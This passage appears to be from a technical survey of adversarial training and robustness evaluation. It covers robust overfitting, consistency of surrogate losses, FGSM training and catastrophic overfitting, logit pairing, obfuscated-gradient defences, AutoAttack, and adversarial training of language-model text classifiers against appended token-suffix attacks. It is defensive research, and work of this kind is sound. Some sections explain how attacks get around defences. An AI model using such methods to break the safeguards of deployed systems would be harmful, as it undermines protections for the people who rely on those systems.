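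The size of the decline also depends on the attack used to measure it. For the PGD-trained network, it is 6.5 points under 40-step PGD but 1.7 under Auto-PGD. The last version's accuracy was 3.17 points higher under Auto-PGD than under plain PGD, even though Auto-PGD is supposed to be the stronger attack. Auto-PGD therefore missed adversarial examples that plain PGD found on at least 3.17% of the test images.

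The experiment doesn't establish that the mismatch causes robust overfitting. With ten classes, BETA runs nine searches for every one that PGD runs, so the training attack is also far more thorough. Robey and colleagues acknowledge the extra computation, but they didn't compare BETA with PGD training given nine times the computation. Their argument applies equally to training images and new ones, so it doesn't explain why accuracy would decline on new images late in training. Mianjy and Arora's CIFAR-10 experiments also suggest caution, because the reflected loss made almost no difference to training, though they trained for only 20 passes over the data.

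If the attack finds the true maximum of cross-entropy, a small enough robust loss guarantees robustness. Robey and colleagues' conclusion that training against this maximum guarantees no improvement in robustness is therefore too strong in that case. BETA training gives a tighter bound, because the cross-entropy at the point it returns can't exceed the maximum over the ball. If its search is exact, that point is an error whenever the ball contains one, so the average cross-entropy at these points, divided by log 2, bounds the share of inputs with an adversarial example. Both guarantees fail if the search misses the maximum.

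### Whether a low robust loss means few errors

The mismatch can affect training even with two classes, where it no longer affects the attacker. Even if training brings the robust loss as close as possible to its minimum, the robust error (the share of inputs that an attacker can turn into errors) might still be far from its own minimum. Theorists call a loss consistent if this can't happen for any distribution of data. Their theorems assume an attack that always finds the worst point, so any weakness of PGD is an additional problem.

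Logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, is consistent in ordinary classification but not under attack. Frank and Niles-Weed give a counterexample adapted from earlier work. Each label is a fair coin flip, and the inputs of both classes are spread evenly over a ball so small that the attacker can move any input to any other. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, and no classifier can do better.

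A classifier whose score is 0.01 at the centre of the ball and −0.01 everywhere else has a robust error of 100%, because the attacker can always reach a point with the wrong sign. But its robust loss is log(1 + e^0.01), or 0.698, and the lowest possible value is 0.693. Shrinking the scores towards zero brings the loss arbitrarily close to that minimum, while the error stays at 100%.

Frank and Niles-Weed prove that this is the only kind of obstacle. Let φ(z) be the loss at margin z. Under mild conditions, φ is consistent under attack exactly when some z satisfies

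½φ(z) + ½φ(−z) < φ(0).

With such a loss, a classifier facing an even chance of either label has a lower expected loss if it favours one label than if it gives a score of zero. No convex loss meets the condition, because the average of a convex function at z and −z is never below its value at 0. The ρ-margin loss meets it because it equals 1 for negative margins and falls linearly to 0 at a margin of ρ, so at z = ρ the average is 0.5, while φ(0) is 1. However, this loss is flat wherever the network is wrong, so those inputs give gradient descent a gradient of zero.

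Earlier results had suggested the same. *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (Bao, Scott and Sugiyama, 2020) showed that no convex loss is calibrated for linear classifiers under attack. Calibration is a version of consistency that considers one input at a time. When the two labels are about equally likely, a convex loss favours scores near zero, and an attacker can most easily push inputs with those scores across the boundary. In one illustration, 10.4% of the inputs were close enough to the boundary to be vulnerable under a convex hinge loss, compared with 1.2% under a non-convex ramp loss.

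Bao and colleagues stated that calibration always implies consistency, but withdrew this in a correction after Awasthi and colleagues found a counterexample. *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (2021) reports that many commonly used losses have no consistency guarantee under attack. It also proves that some losses are consistent under realisability assumptions (roughly, that some available classifier makes no errors even under attack). Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues showed in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (2022) that no convex loss can be consistent under attack.

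A loss is inconsistent if it fails on even one distribution, and the coin-flip distribution is unusual. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) links the success of convex losses to whether essentially only one classifier achieves the lowest possible robust error on the data. For two classes that follow bell curves of equal width, the classifier is unique in this sense exactly when the attacker's radius is less than half the distance between their centres.

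The outlook is better still if some classifier makes no errors under attack, as happens when the two classes lie more than 2ε apart. Frank (2025) proves in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* that the robust error is then at most the robust loss divided by φ(0), which is log 2 for logistic loss. This familiar upper bound holds for any data, but when the classes are separated, the robust loss can get arbitrarily close to zero. Photographs of clearly different objects plausibly satisfy this condition, since a change of 8/255 per pixel is far too small to turn one into another.

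Noisy labels weaken the guarantee. In one of Frank's examples, the classes are again well separated, but each label has only a 75% chance of being correct. For logistic loss, the excess robust error can then be up to 20 times the excess robust loss, where "excess" means the amount above the minimum. A classifier whose robust loss is 0.01 above the minimum could therefore have robust accuracy up to 20 percentage points below the maximum. Frank notes that a smaller constant may be possible.

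These results hold when the classifier can be any function. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) considers restricted families, including linear classifiers and networks with one hidden layer. Under mild assumptions, it proves that no useful bound of this kind holds across all distributions for the worst-case version of a convex loss, and it derives bounds for the ρ-margin loss. For more than two classes, *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions* (2023) adds a smooth term to cross-entropy-type losses and proves bounds for the resulting training objective.

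A lower value of a consistent loss need not mean fewer errors, because consistency concerns only classifiers near the loss's minimum. In *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) prove that only a rescaled 0-1 loss, plus a constant that may differ between labels, always ranks classifiers in the same order as their robust error. They also prove that cross-entropy can be lower for a classifier with almost no robust accuracy than for one with perfect robust accuracy. Their setting lets an attacker divide a total budget among the inputs and includes the usual fixed radius as a special case.

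Such a reversal can occur with only two classes. A network with a worst-case margin of 0.001 on every input has no adversarial examples and a robust loss of 0.693. A network with a worst-case margin of −0.001 on 99% of inputs and 10 on the rest can be fooled on that 99%, yet its robust loss is lower, at 0.687. Reversals this extreme require losses near log 2, because a robust loss close to zero limits the error rate directly. Le and colleagues found milder reversals in practice, where cross-entropy and classification error under their attack ranked pairs of trained CIFAR-10 networks in opposite orders.

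## Networks trained against a single gradient step

Robey and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 against the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that takes one gradient step. The last version of the network classified 75.43% of the unperturbed test images correctly, but 94.22% of the same images after FGSM had perturbed them. Ten steps of PGD cut its accuracy to 1.49%, and Auto-PGD cut it to 0.00%. This outcome is consistent with Gao and colleagues' theorem, which bounds only the loss under the training attack.

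An accuracy that rises under attack is a warning sign. An attacker can leave an image unchanged, so the worst allowed perturbation can never raise accuracy. Here FGSM was less effective than no attack at all, turning wrong answers into right ones on at least 18.79% of the test images. Accuracy can also rise under attack before the network has lost all its robustness. The version that did best on validation images had an accuracy of 94.26% under FGSM and 81.96% without an attack, yet it still classified 42.64% of images correctly under ten-step PGD.

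### A cheap attack for training

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived FGSM by treating the loss as a linear function of the input. If g is the gradient at x, then

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + δ·g.

Let g be the gradient of the loss at x. When each coordinate of δ can be at most ε in size, the linear approximation L(x) + g·δ is largest at δ = ε·sign(g), where it equals L(x) + ε‖g‖₁. If the loss is linear over all such δ, no attack within this limit can reach a higher loss.

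Goodfellow and colleagues also trained a network on these perturbed inputs. On MNIST, its error rate under FGSM was 17.9%, compared with 89.4% for the same kind of network after ordinary training.

The appeal of FGSM training is its speed. Seven-step PGD needs seven gradient computations to attack each batch of images and an eighth to update the weights, while FGSM needs two in total. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, measured 25 seconds per pass through CIFAR-10 with FGSM and 105 seconds with seven-step PGD. With a random starting point and some general speed-ups, FGSM training reached 45% accuracy under PGD attack in about 6 minutes, while PGD training with the same speed-ups took 17 minutes.

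### A loss surface that bends

FGSM jumps straight to the edge of the ball, so it can pass over an adversarial example on the way. Take a two-class network with a single input x = 0, let the attacker choose any point of [−1, 1], and let the margin be

f(x) = 1 − 4x + 12·max(0, x − 0.5).

The margin falls from 1 at x = 0 to −1 at x = 0.5, then climbs to 3 at x = 1. Every point between 0.25 and 0.625 is an adversarial example. The gradient at 0 correctly shows that the loss rises to the right, but a full step of length 1 lands at x = 1, where the network is more confident than at the start and the cross-entropy has fallen from 0.31 to 0.05. PGD with steps of 0.25 reaches the adversarial example at x = 0.5 after two steps.

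Training can produce such a bend even when it is not designed to weaken the attack. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the sign function has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so the weight update does not account for how the perturbation will change with the new weights. The update lowers the loss at the point FGSM reached but does not control the loss between that point and x. In the example, raising the margin at x = 1 does not raise it at x = 0.5.

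Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measure the bend by the largest error of the linear approximation anywhere in the ball:

γ(ε, x) = max over δ of |L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ·g|.

In the example, γ is 1.34, because the gradient predicts a loss of 1.39 at x = 1 and the actual loss is 0.05. Qin and colleagues trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, varying the number of PGD steps in the training attack. γ was of order 10 with one or two steps and of order 0.1 with four or more. Robust accuracy, measured with a separate search for each wrong class, also showed a gap between these two groups.

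| Steps in the training attack | Accuracy under attack | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 84.42% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 83.67% |
| 4 | 45.91% | 87.70% |
| 8 | 46.03% | 87.20% |
| 16 | 46.14% | 86.78% |

FGSM falls short of the maximum loss in the ball by at most 2γ, because the loss at the point it returns is at least L(x) + ε‖g‖₁ − γ and the loss anywhere in the ball is at most L(x) + ε‖g‖₁ + γ. If γ is 0.1 and the loss under FGSM is below 0.49, the maximum is below 0.69, so the ball contains no adversarial example. The bound is useless when γ is near 10, because the maximum could then exceed the FGSM loss by about 20.

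This compares attack loss with robust loss, which Gao and colleagues' theorem does not do. But γ is itself a maximum over the ball, and Qin and colleagues estimated it with 50 steps of gradient ascent. Their estimate can be too low for the same reasons that PGD can miss an adversarial example.

They also used γ as a penalty during training. A network trained to keep γ small, with two search steps per batch, reached 44.50% accuracy under their strongest attack, compared with 0% for two-step adversarial training. On ImageNet at ε = 4/255, the full method, which also penalises the change in loss that the gradient predicts, scored 47.0% with two steps. Adversarial training with 30 steps scored 39.7% and took five times as long.

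### Label leaking and the degenerate minimum

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained an ImageNet network against a one-step attack that pushes each image towards the class the network considers least likely. With changes of up to 16 out of 255 per pixel, the network's accuracy under this attack was 73.9%, compared with 29.5% for an ordinary network. Repeating the same attack in small steps reduced the trained network's accuracy to 1.5%.

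"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" reports that networks trained with FGSM reached much higher accuracy on FGSM images than on clean ones. The paper calls this label leaking and suggests that the perturbation reveals the true label, which FGSM uses to compute it. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, the gradient of the loss is the gradient of the network's output f multiplied by −y and a positive number, so the perturbation is −y·ε·sign(∇f). Relative to sign(∇f), images from the two classes shift in opposite directions, and a network that detects the shift can infer the label.

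Kurakin and colleagues found that label leaking disappeared when the attack did not use the true label. However, *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning* (2017) reports that leaking occurs even without true labels, and that a step in the attack's direction lowers the loss. This suggests that leaking comes from the shape of the loss surface as well as from the label hidden in the perturbation.

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues traced the failure to the training objective in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017). A sufficiently flexible network can minimise its loss under FGSM without becoming robust, if FGSM's linear approximation of the loss is so poor that the attack returns harmless points. They call this a degenerate minimum and compare it to reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on its formal objective through behaviour its designer did not intend.

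Their measurements on Kurakin and colleagues' network support this account. The average cosine similarity between one-step and multi-step perturbations was 0.13 for an ordinary network and 0.02 for the trained one, where the two attacks pointed in almost unrelated directions. The trained network's average gradient size was 0.17, larger than the ordinary network's 0.10, so the gradient had not vanished. The attack fails here because the gradient is misleading, whereas in the overconfident networks of earlier sections the gradient is too small and a better-scaled loss restores the attack.

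Perturbations computed on a different, undefended network caused an error rate of 36.3%, while one-step perturbations computed on the trained network itself caused only 26.6%. An attacker with full access to the weights therefore did worse than one without it. To fix this, Tramèr and colleagues added perturbations computed on other, fixed networks to the training data. Training cannot weaken those perturbations, so it can no longer lower that part of the loss by weakening the attack.

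### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong and colleagues showed in 2020 that FGSM training can work, and named its sudden failure catastrophic overfitting. They trained several networks at ε = 8/255 and tested them using 50-step PGD with ten restarts. Accuracy was 0.00% when training started FGSM at the original image, and 46.06% when it started FGSM at a random point in the ε-ball and used a step of 10/255. With the same random start and a step of 16/255, accuracy was again 0.00%.

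The word "overfitting" is slightly misleading, because accuracy under PGD collapses on the training images too. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes the collapse as overfitting to a weak attack, and reports the same collapse when training uses a one-step version of another attack, DeepFool.

FGSM training can produce real robustness. Wong and colleagues trained a small MNIST network with FGSM from random starts and tested it with an exact verifier at a radius of 0.1. Its verified accuracy was 96.8%, compared with 96.7% for a PGD-trained network of the same design.

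*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) recorded the collapse on CIFAR-10. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss under PGD had never been more than 5% above the loss under FGSM, so FGSM had been almost as strong an attack as PGD.

"Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training" measures gradient alignment, the average cosine between the gradient at x and the gradient at a random point in the ball around x, which is 1 if the loss is linear. Alignment dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 when the FGSM-trained network's robustness to iterative attacks collapsed. The paper also proves that, for a single-layer convolutional network with random weights, alignment is at least 0.5 in the limit of many filters and image patches, which helps explain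 why FGSM works early in training.

In a network with only four filters, the collapse was traced to one filter that had become an edge detector. This filter amplifies small amounts of noise, and the amplified noise switches many hidden units on or off, which changes the gradient. Setting the filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. No comparable filter was found in deep networks.

### Random starts and gradient alignment

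Wong and colleagues suggested that random starts help because they expose the network to perturbations throughout the ball, whereas plain FGSM produces only perturbations at its corners. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training with ten-step PGD and moving every final perturbation to a corner. Accuracy under attack was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so the variety of perturbations does not explain why random starts help.

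Their own explanation is that a random start shortens the perturbation. With the recommended step of 10/255, the average perturbation is about as long as a plain FGSM perturbation of size 7/255, and a linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no randomness reached 45.35%, compared with 45.60% for FGSM with a random start. In the one-dimensional example, halving the step makes FGSM land on the adversarial example at x = 0.5. A shorter step only postpones the problem, since the random start raised the largest workable radius from 6/255 to 9/255, but accuracy under attack was 0% at 10/255.

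Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss:

1 − cos(∇L(x), ∇L(x + η)),

where η is a random point in the ball. The penalty depends on the direction of the gradients and not on their length, so a network cannot reduce it merely by making its gradients small. It prevented the collapse at every radius they tried, up to 32/255. The drawback is that training must differentiate through a gradient, which made it three times slower than FGSM training. By Wong and colleagues' timings, seven-step PGD is about four times slower, so GradAlign gives up much of the saving.

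### Causes and cures since 2022

The training data can cause the collapse. *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022) induces it by giving the training images features that identify the class but that a small perturbation can change. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) treats the perturbation as a backdoor trigger, a pattern that the network learns to associate with a label. This is close to Kurakin and colleagues' account of label leaking. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that a collapsed network has lost almost all the features that several classes share, but doesn't establish whether losing these features causes the collapse or results from it.

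*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the attack lowers the loss on a few training images, as at x = 1 in the example above, and that such images appear before the collapse. Penalising these images prevented the collapse in the thesis's experiments.

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) gives the most detailed record of catastrophic overfitting. Pan retrained an FGSM network on CIFAR-10 and saved its weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The only reliable warning came 200 to 300 batches earlier, when the directions of the FGSM and PGD perturbations began to diverge. This divergence did not show up in measurements taken once per epoch.

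Pan also kept a running average of the weights, which stayed robust throughout. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69% to 77% of the robustness. Pan concludes that the weights drift along directions in which the training loss is nearly flat, so training does almost nothing to bring them back. This differs from the explanation that the degenerate minimum attracts the network.

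A 7.5% change in the loss is weaker evidence of flatness than it seems. Pan's training protocol spreads 40% of each label evenly over all ten classes, so even a perfect fit has a loss of about 1.44, while a network that guesses uniformly has a loss of 2.30. A 7.5% change is therefore between an eighth and a fifth of the range between those two values.

To counter collapse, Pan replaces the weights with their running average whenever validation accuracy under ten-step PGD drops more than 8 points below its best. The underlying training method collapsed in two of four runs without this reset and in none of four with it. In one run, raising the threshold from 8 to 10 points delayed the reset by one pass through the data and lowered the final accuracy from 50.61% to 7.94%. The reset doesn't rescue plain FGSM training, because the averaged weights eventually drift too. Pan acknowledges that four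 runs without a collapse are consistent with a true failure rate as high as 53%.

The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255 for some of the roughly 20 fast methods that Pan compares. Each figure is for the version of the network that did best against PGD on validation images, which is why plain FGSM doesn't score zero.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
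| FGSM | 37.28% | 16.62% | 14.87% |
| FGSM with random start | 43.09% | 21.42% | 16.33% |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 25.37% | 17.87% |
| NuAT | 50.10% | 14.41% | 10.20% |
| Pan's method | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% |

The best one-step methods now match multi-step training, but a method that does well on one data set may do badly on another. NuAT, which penalises differences between the network's scores on clean and perturbed images, is among the best on CIFAR-10 but worse than plain FGSM on the other two data sets. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) notes that N-FGSM, which adds more noise before the gradient step, still collapses at larger perturbation radii, and investigates whether techniques from certified training can help. *SORA* (2026) proposes using second-order information in the attack, which in principle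 accounts for some of the curvature that FGSM ignores.

### Whether more steps prevent the collapse

Multi-step training can fail in the same way if the steps are few and long. Qin and colleagues' two-step network had no robustness at 8/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a two-step network successfully at that radius, using a different training schedule and steps of half the radius. At larger radii, however, two-step training collapsed. "Free" adversarial training, which saves time by using each gradient computation to update both the weights and the perturbation, also collapsed at larger radii. Adding GradAlign to two-step training prevented the collapse at 16/255.

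No collapse appeared with ten steps at any radius up to 16/255. This fits the curvature explanation, since each step relies on the linear approximation over only a fifth of the radius. However, the result covers only particular networks and radii, so it does not guarantee that ten-step attacks will always avoid collapse.

A milder version of the problem may persist in multi-step training. When Qin and colleagues strengthened the test attack, the accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network fell by 5.64 points, from 54.43% to 48.79%. The network trained with their linearity penalty lost only 2.18 points. Qin and colleagues suggest that standard adversarial training may make gradients somewhat less useful to an attacker.

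A test attack with several steps can also be too weak to reveal a collapse. In Pan's experiment, accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% while ten-step PGD was breaking the network. One of Pan's collapsed runs kept a high validation accuracy under ten-step PGD after losing its robustness on test images, so a safeguard that relies on that attack would have missed the collapse.

### An inner attack on a pruned copy

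Computation is also a concern when training language models against attacks. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that classify text, for example as positive or negative reviews. The training attack uses PGD to perturb the model's internal representation of the text, and eight PGD steps account for about two-thirds of the computation.

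He and colleagues keep the number of steps the same but reduce the computation in each one. They remove some neurons from a copy of the model, run PGD on the copy, and apply the resulting perturbation to the full model. They multiply each neuron's activation by the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation, and keep the neurons for which the product is largest in absolute value.

Their Theorem 3 bounds what the attack loses. Let G_s be the difference at step s between the progress PGD would make using the full model's gradient and the progress it makes using the copy's gradient, both measured by the full model's loss. Let M_s be the square root of the summed squares of the removed neurons' products at that step. Under local regularity conditions and with high probability, K steps of size η satisfy

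Σ G_s ≤ C·η·Σ M_s + a term that is small compared with Kη,

where C is a constant that depends on the model. Removing a random quarter of the neurons removes a quarter of the summed squares on average, which makes M_s about half as large as it would be if every neuron were gone. Removing the quarter with the smallest products makes it much smaller.

The choice of which neurons to remove matters as much in practice. He and colleagues tested a model with 1.4 billion parameters on film reviews, using an attack that appends a string of optimised tokens to the text. The attack succeeded 26% of the time when training used the full model for its inner attack. Using a copy with 25% of its neurons removed for the inner attack raised this to 33% and cut the computation per training step by about a fifth. Removing 50% raised it to 89%, and removing 75% raised it to 95%, close to the 97% for a model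 with no defence. Removing 25% at random also gave 95%.

The theorem compares the copy's attack with PGD on the full model, not with the worst perturbation. If M_s is zero, the copy's attack is as good as PGD on the full model to first order, but both can still miss the same adversarial examples.

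## Image classifiers retested with stronger attacks

The image classifiers that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 are the best evidence that PGD is a reliable attack, because later attacks lowered their accuracy by only a few percentage points. Several other defences looked at least as strong under PGD but lost nearly all their robustness when someone ran the attack for longer, restarted it more often or changed how it computed the gradient.

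### A hundred thousand restarts

When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times around single test images, the runs reached many separate local maxima with similar losses. Two of these maxima were about as far apart as two random points in the ball would be expected to be, and their perturbations were at nearly 90° to each other. Along the straight line between them, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed considerably higher than at a random point.

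From this, Mądry and colleagues conjecture that no first-order attack (one that uses only gradients of the loss) will find significantly better local maxima than PGD. They compare this with cryptography, where a system only has to resist attackers with a realistic amount of computing power. If the conjecture holds, a network that withstands PGD also withstands every other first-order attack, even if adversarial examples remain somewhere in the ball.

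Their other attacks supported the conjecture. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, 20-step PGD reduced accuracy to 45.8%, PGD on a margin-based loss reduced it to 46.8%, and perturbations computed on a separately trained copy of the network reduced it to 64.2%. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the strongest attack, PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts, reduced accuracy to 89.3%.

The restarts provide little evidence about rare maxima. If PGD reaches an unusually high peak from a fraction p of starting points, the chance that 100,000 random starts all miss it is (1 − p)^100,000, which is 5% when p is 0.00003. The experiment can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only peaks that PGD reaches from more than about 3 in 100,000 starting points. In high dimensions, a peak can fall below that threshold even if it attracts PGD from most of the range of every coordinate. In the ball around a CIFAR-10 image, a box that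 spans 99% of the allowed range in each of the 3,072 coordinates fills about 4 parts in 100 trillion of the volume, so 100,000 random starts would almost certainly miss a peak that PGD reaches from everywhere in that box but nowhere else.

Similar losses also don't guarantee the same label. The MNIST network's accuracy against 40-step PGD was 93.2% with one start and 90.4% with twenty, so the extra starts exposed errors on another 2.8% of the images even though the losses were clustered.

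### Later attacks on the same networks

Croce and Hein attacked both networks with AutoAttack in 2020. Accuracy under attack fell from the previously reported 47.04% to 44.04% on CIFAR-10, and from 89.62% to 88.50% on MNIST. The earlier attack had missed adversarial examples for about 300 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, or 6% of the images that had withstood it. The MultiTargeted attack had already reduced the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 44.05%. This agreement is reassuring, but both attacks rely heavily on targeted gradient searches and could miss the same adversarial examples.

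Croce and Hein also tested whether PGD reaches the highest loss that a gradient attack can. They ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps at each of seven fixed step sizes and compared it with their own Auto-PGD. On the networks of Mądry and colleagues and on two others, the fixed-step runs levelled off at a lower loss than Auto-PGD reached. A loss that has stopped rising therefore doesn't prove that an attack has found the highest maximum that gradients can find, let alone the highest that exists. These results are consistent only with a weaker form of the conjecture, in which the higher maxima make little difference to accuracy.

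On MNIST, the strongest component of AutoAttack was a random search that uses no gradients. It lowered the accuracy to 88.56%, while neither version of Auto-PGD got below 90.57%. The comparison slightly favors the random search, because Auto-PGD ran without random restarts, which help on this network. Still, the attack with less information did better, which is one of the usual signs that gradients are a poor guide. The same happened on the other MNIST networks that Croce and Hein tested. The random search was the best of the four attacks, or tied for best, on all nine.

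### Adversarial logit pairing

In March 2018, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, reported the first substantial robustness on ImageNet. Logits are the scores that a network gives to the classes. Adversarial logit pairing (ALP) trains on unperturbed images x_i and attacked versions x̃_i, and adds a penalty when the two get different scores:

J + λ·(1/m) Σ D(f(x_i), f(x̃_i)).

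Here J is the usual training loss on a batch of m images and their attacked versions, f gives the network's scores, D is an ℓ2 measure of the difference between the scores for an image and its attacked version, and λ is the penalty's weight. Ordinary adversarial training only trains the network to give x_i and x̃_i the same label. Kannan and colleagues hoped that training it to give them similar scores would lead to better internal representations.

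ALP reached 27.9% accuracy under targeted attacks that changed each pixel by up to 16/255. A targeted attack tries to make the classifier choose a particular wrong class. The same adversarial training without ALP's penalty reached 3.9%, and the best earlier defence reached 1.5%.

The attacks in that test took at most 10 steps of at most 2/255 each, so they could move a pixel by at most 20/255. The allowed range around each pixel is 32/255 wide, so an attack that started at a random point might not have been able to cross the ball. The new penalty also has the same weakness as the attack loss. It compares x_i with only the one point that the training attack returned, so a network can lower it either by keeping its scores steady throughout the ball or by making the attack get stuck at a harmless point.

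Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested the ImageNet network that Kannan and colleagues had released. They first raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 in the evaluation code that came with it, which significantly reduced accuracy. Their own PGD attack, with up to 1,000 steps, reduced accuracy to 0.6% and produced the attacker's chosen class 98.6% of the time. When the attack counted any wrong class as a success, accuracy fell to 0.1%. An ordinary network was about equally vulnerable at this radius, but the attack needed more steps on the ALP network because the loss around its inputs was lower and more uneven.

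Kannan and colleagues acknowledged this result but told Engstrom and colleagues that the published figures came from networks they had not released. The 0.6% therefore shows that the released network is not robust. It also makes the 27.9% doubtful, although Engstrom and colleagues did not test the network behind that figure.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested more data sets and two methods related to ALP. Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the scores of two randomly chosen unperturbed images, and logit squeezing penalises large scores. Neither runs an attack during training, so if they worked, they would provide robustness with less computation than ALP. Mosbach and colleagues first searched for the best step size and number of steps, then added restarts. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 test images.

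| Data set and training | Default PGD | More and larger steps | With restarts as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| MNIST, clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| MNIST, ALP | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ALP (released network) | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |

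On MNIST, the default attack took 40 steps of 2.55/255. The stronger attack took 200 steps of 50/255. Each of these steps is about two-thirds of the allowed radius, so the attack can jump across small bumps in the loss. For the results in the last column, the attack also used 10,000 restarts on MNIST and 100 on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet.

The strongest attack reversed the ranking of the two networks on Tiny ImageNet. The ALP network led the adversarially trained one by 6.3 points under default PGD but trailed it by 12.7 points under the strongest attack.

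Restarts mattered so much because the loss had many local maxima. Mosbach and colleagues recorded the final losses of 10,000 PGD runs around single MNIST images, for the network with clean logit pairing. On some images, only a good starting point led to a loss above 2.30, which guarantees that a ten-class network is wrong. Mądry and colleagues had instead found tightly clustered final losses. Clustering therefore distinguishes networks on which most runs end equally well from those on which success depends on a lucky starting point.

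ALP on MNIST withstood every attack that Mosbach and colleagues tried, and stayed 0.9 points ahead of adversarial training. They leave open whether the network is really robust or its loss surface caused the attacks to fail even with 10,000 restarts. When they added ALP to full adversarial training, the combination was 1.4 points ahead of adversarial training alone under default PGD but 2.3 points behind under the strongest attack. This suggests that at least part of ALP's apparent benefit came from weakening the attack.

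### Defences without a usable gradient

Logit pairing leaves the network differentiable, so ordinary PGD could break it given enough steps and restarts. Other defences of the time contained components that left PGD without a useful gradient, however many steps it ran. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences accepted at the machine learning conference ICLR 2018 and found that seven relied on such components. Its new attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially.

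Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its derivative is useless because the encoding jumps from one row to the next. An attacker can get around this by computing the network's output with the real encoding and the gradient with a smooth approximation of it. This attack reduced the accuracy of thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 from a reported 80% to 30%.

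A defence called stochastic activation pruning switches off neurons at random each time the network runs, so a gradient from one run is a poor guide to the next. Averaging the gradient over ten runs at each step of the attack reduced the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%. PixelDefend passes an image through a generative model to remove any perturbation, and the long chain of computations makes the gradient vanish. Replacing that chain with a simple approximation when computing the gradient cut the accuracy from a reported 46% to 9%.

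The two defences that did not depend on obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' network kept 47% accuracy. The other defence, which added perturbations from a previously trained network to the training data, kept 15% at half the perturbation radius, consistent with the more modest claims made for it. Thermometer encoding kept 30%, so it did worse than adversarial training with no encoding. A likely reason is that its training used an attack that the encoding had already weakened.

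### How AutoAttack works

These repairs took expert work on each defence. Croce and Hein wanted a test that would run the same way on every network with no settings to choose. AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of its four attacks causes an error:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy, from one starting point.
- Auto-PGD on a rescaled margin, run once for each of the nine most likely wrong classes.
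- FAB, a gradient attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, also run for nine classes.
- Square Attack, a random search that reads the network's scores up to 5,000 times and uses no gradients.

The first three take 100 steps per run. Auto-PGD starts with a step size of 2ε, the full width of the ball, and reviews it at set checkpoints, which for 100 steps fall after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size at a checkpoint in either of two cases:

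- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss;
- the step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since.

After halving the step size, the attack resumes from the best point found so far. Large early steps explore the ball, and small later ones increase the loss in the most promising region. The second rule also stops the attack from cycling between the same points. Each move combines 75% of the new step with 25% of the previous move.

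The rescaled margin, called the difference of logits ratio, is

−(s_y − max s_i) / (s_(1) − s_(3)),

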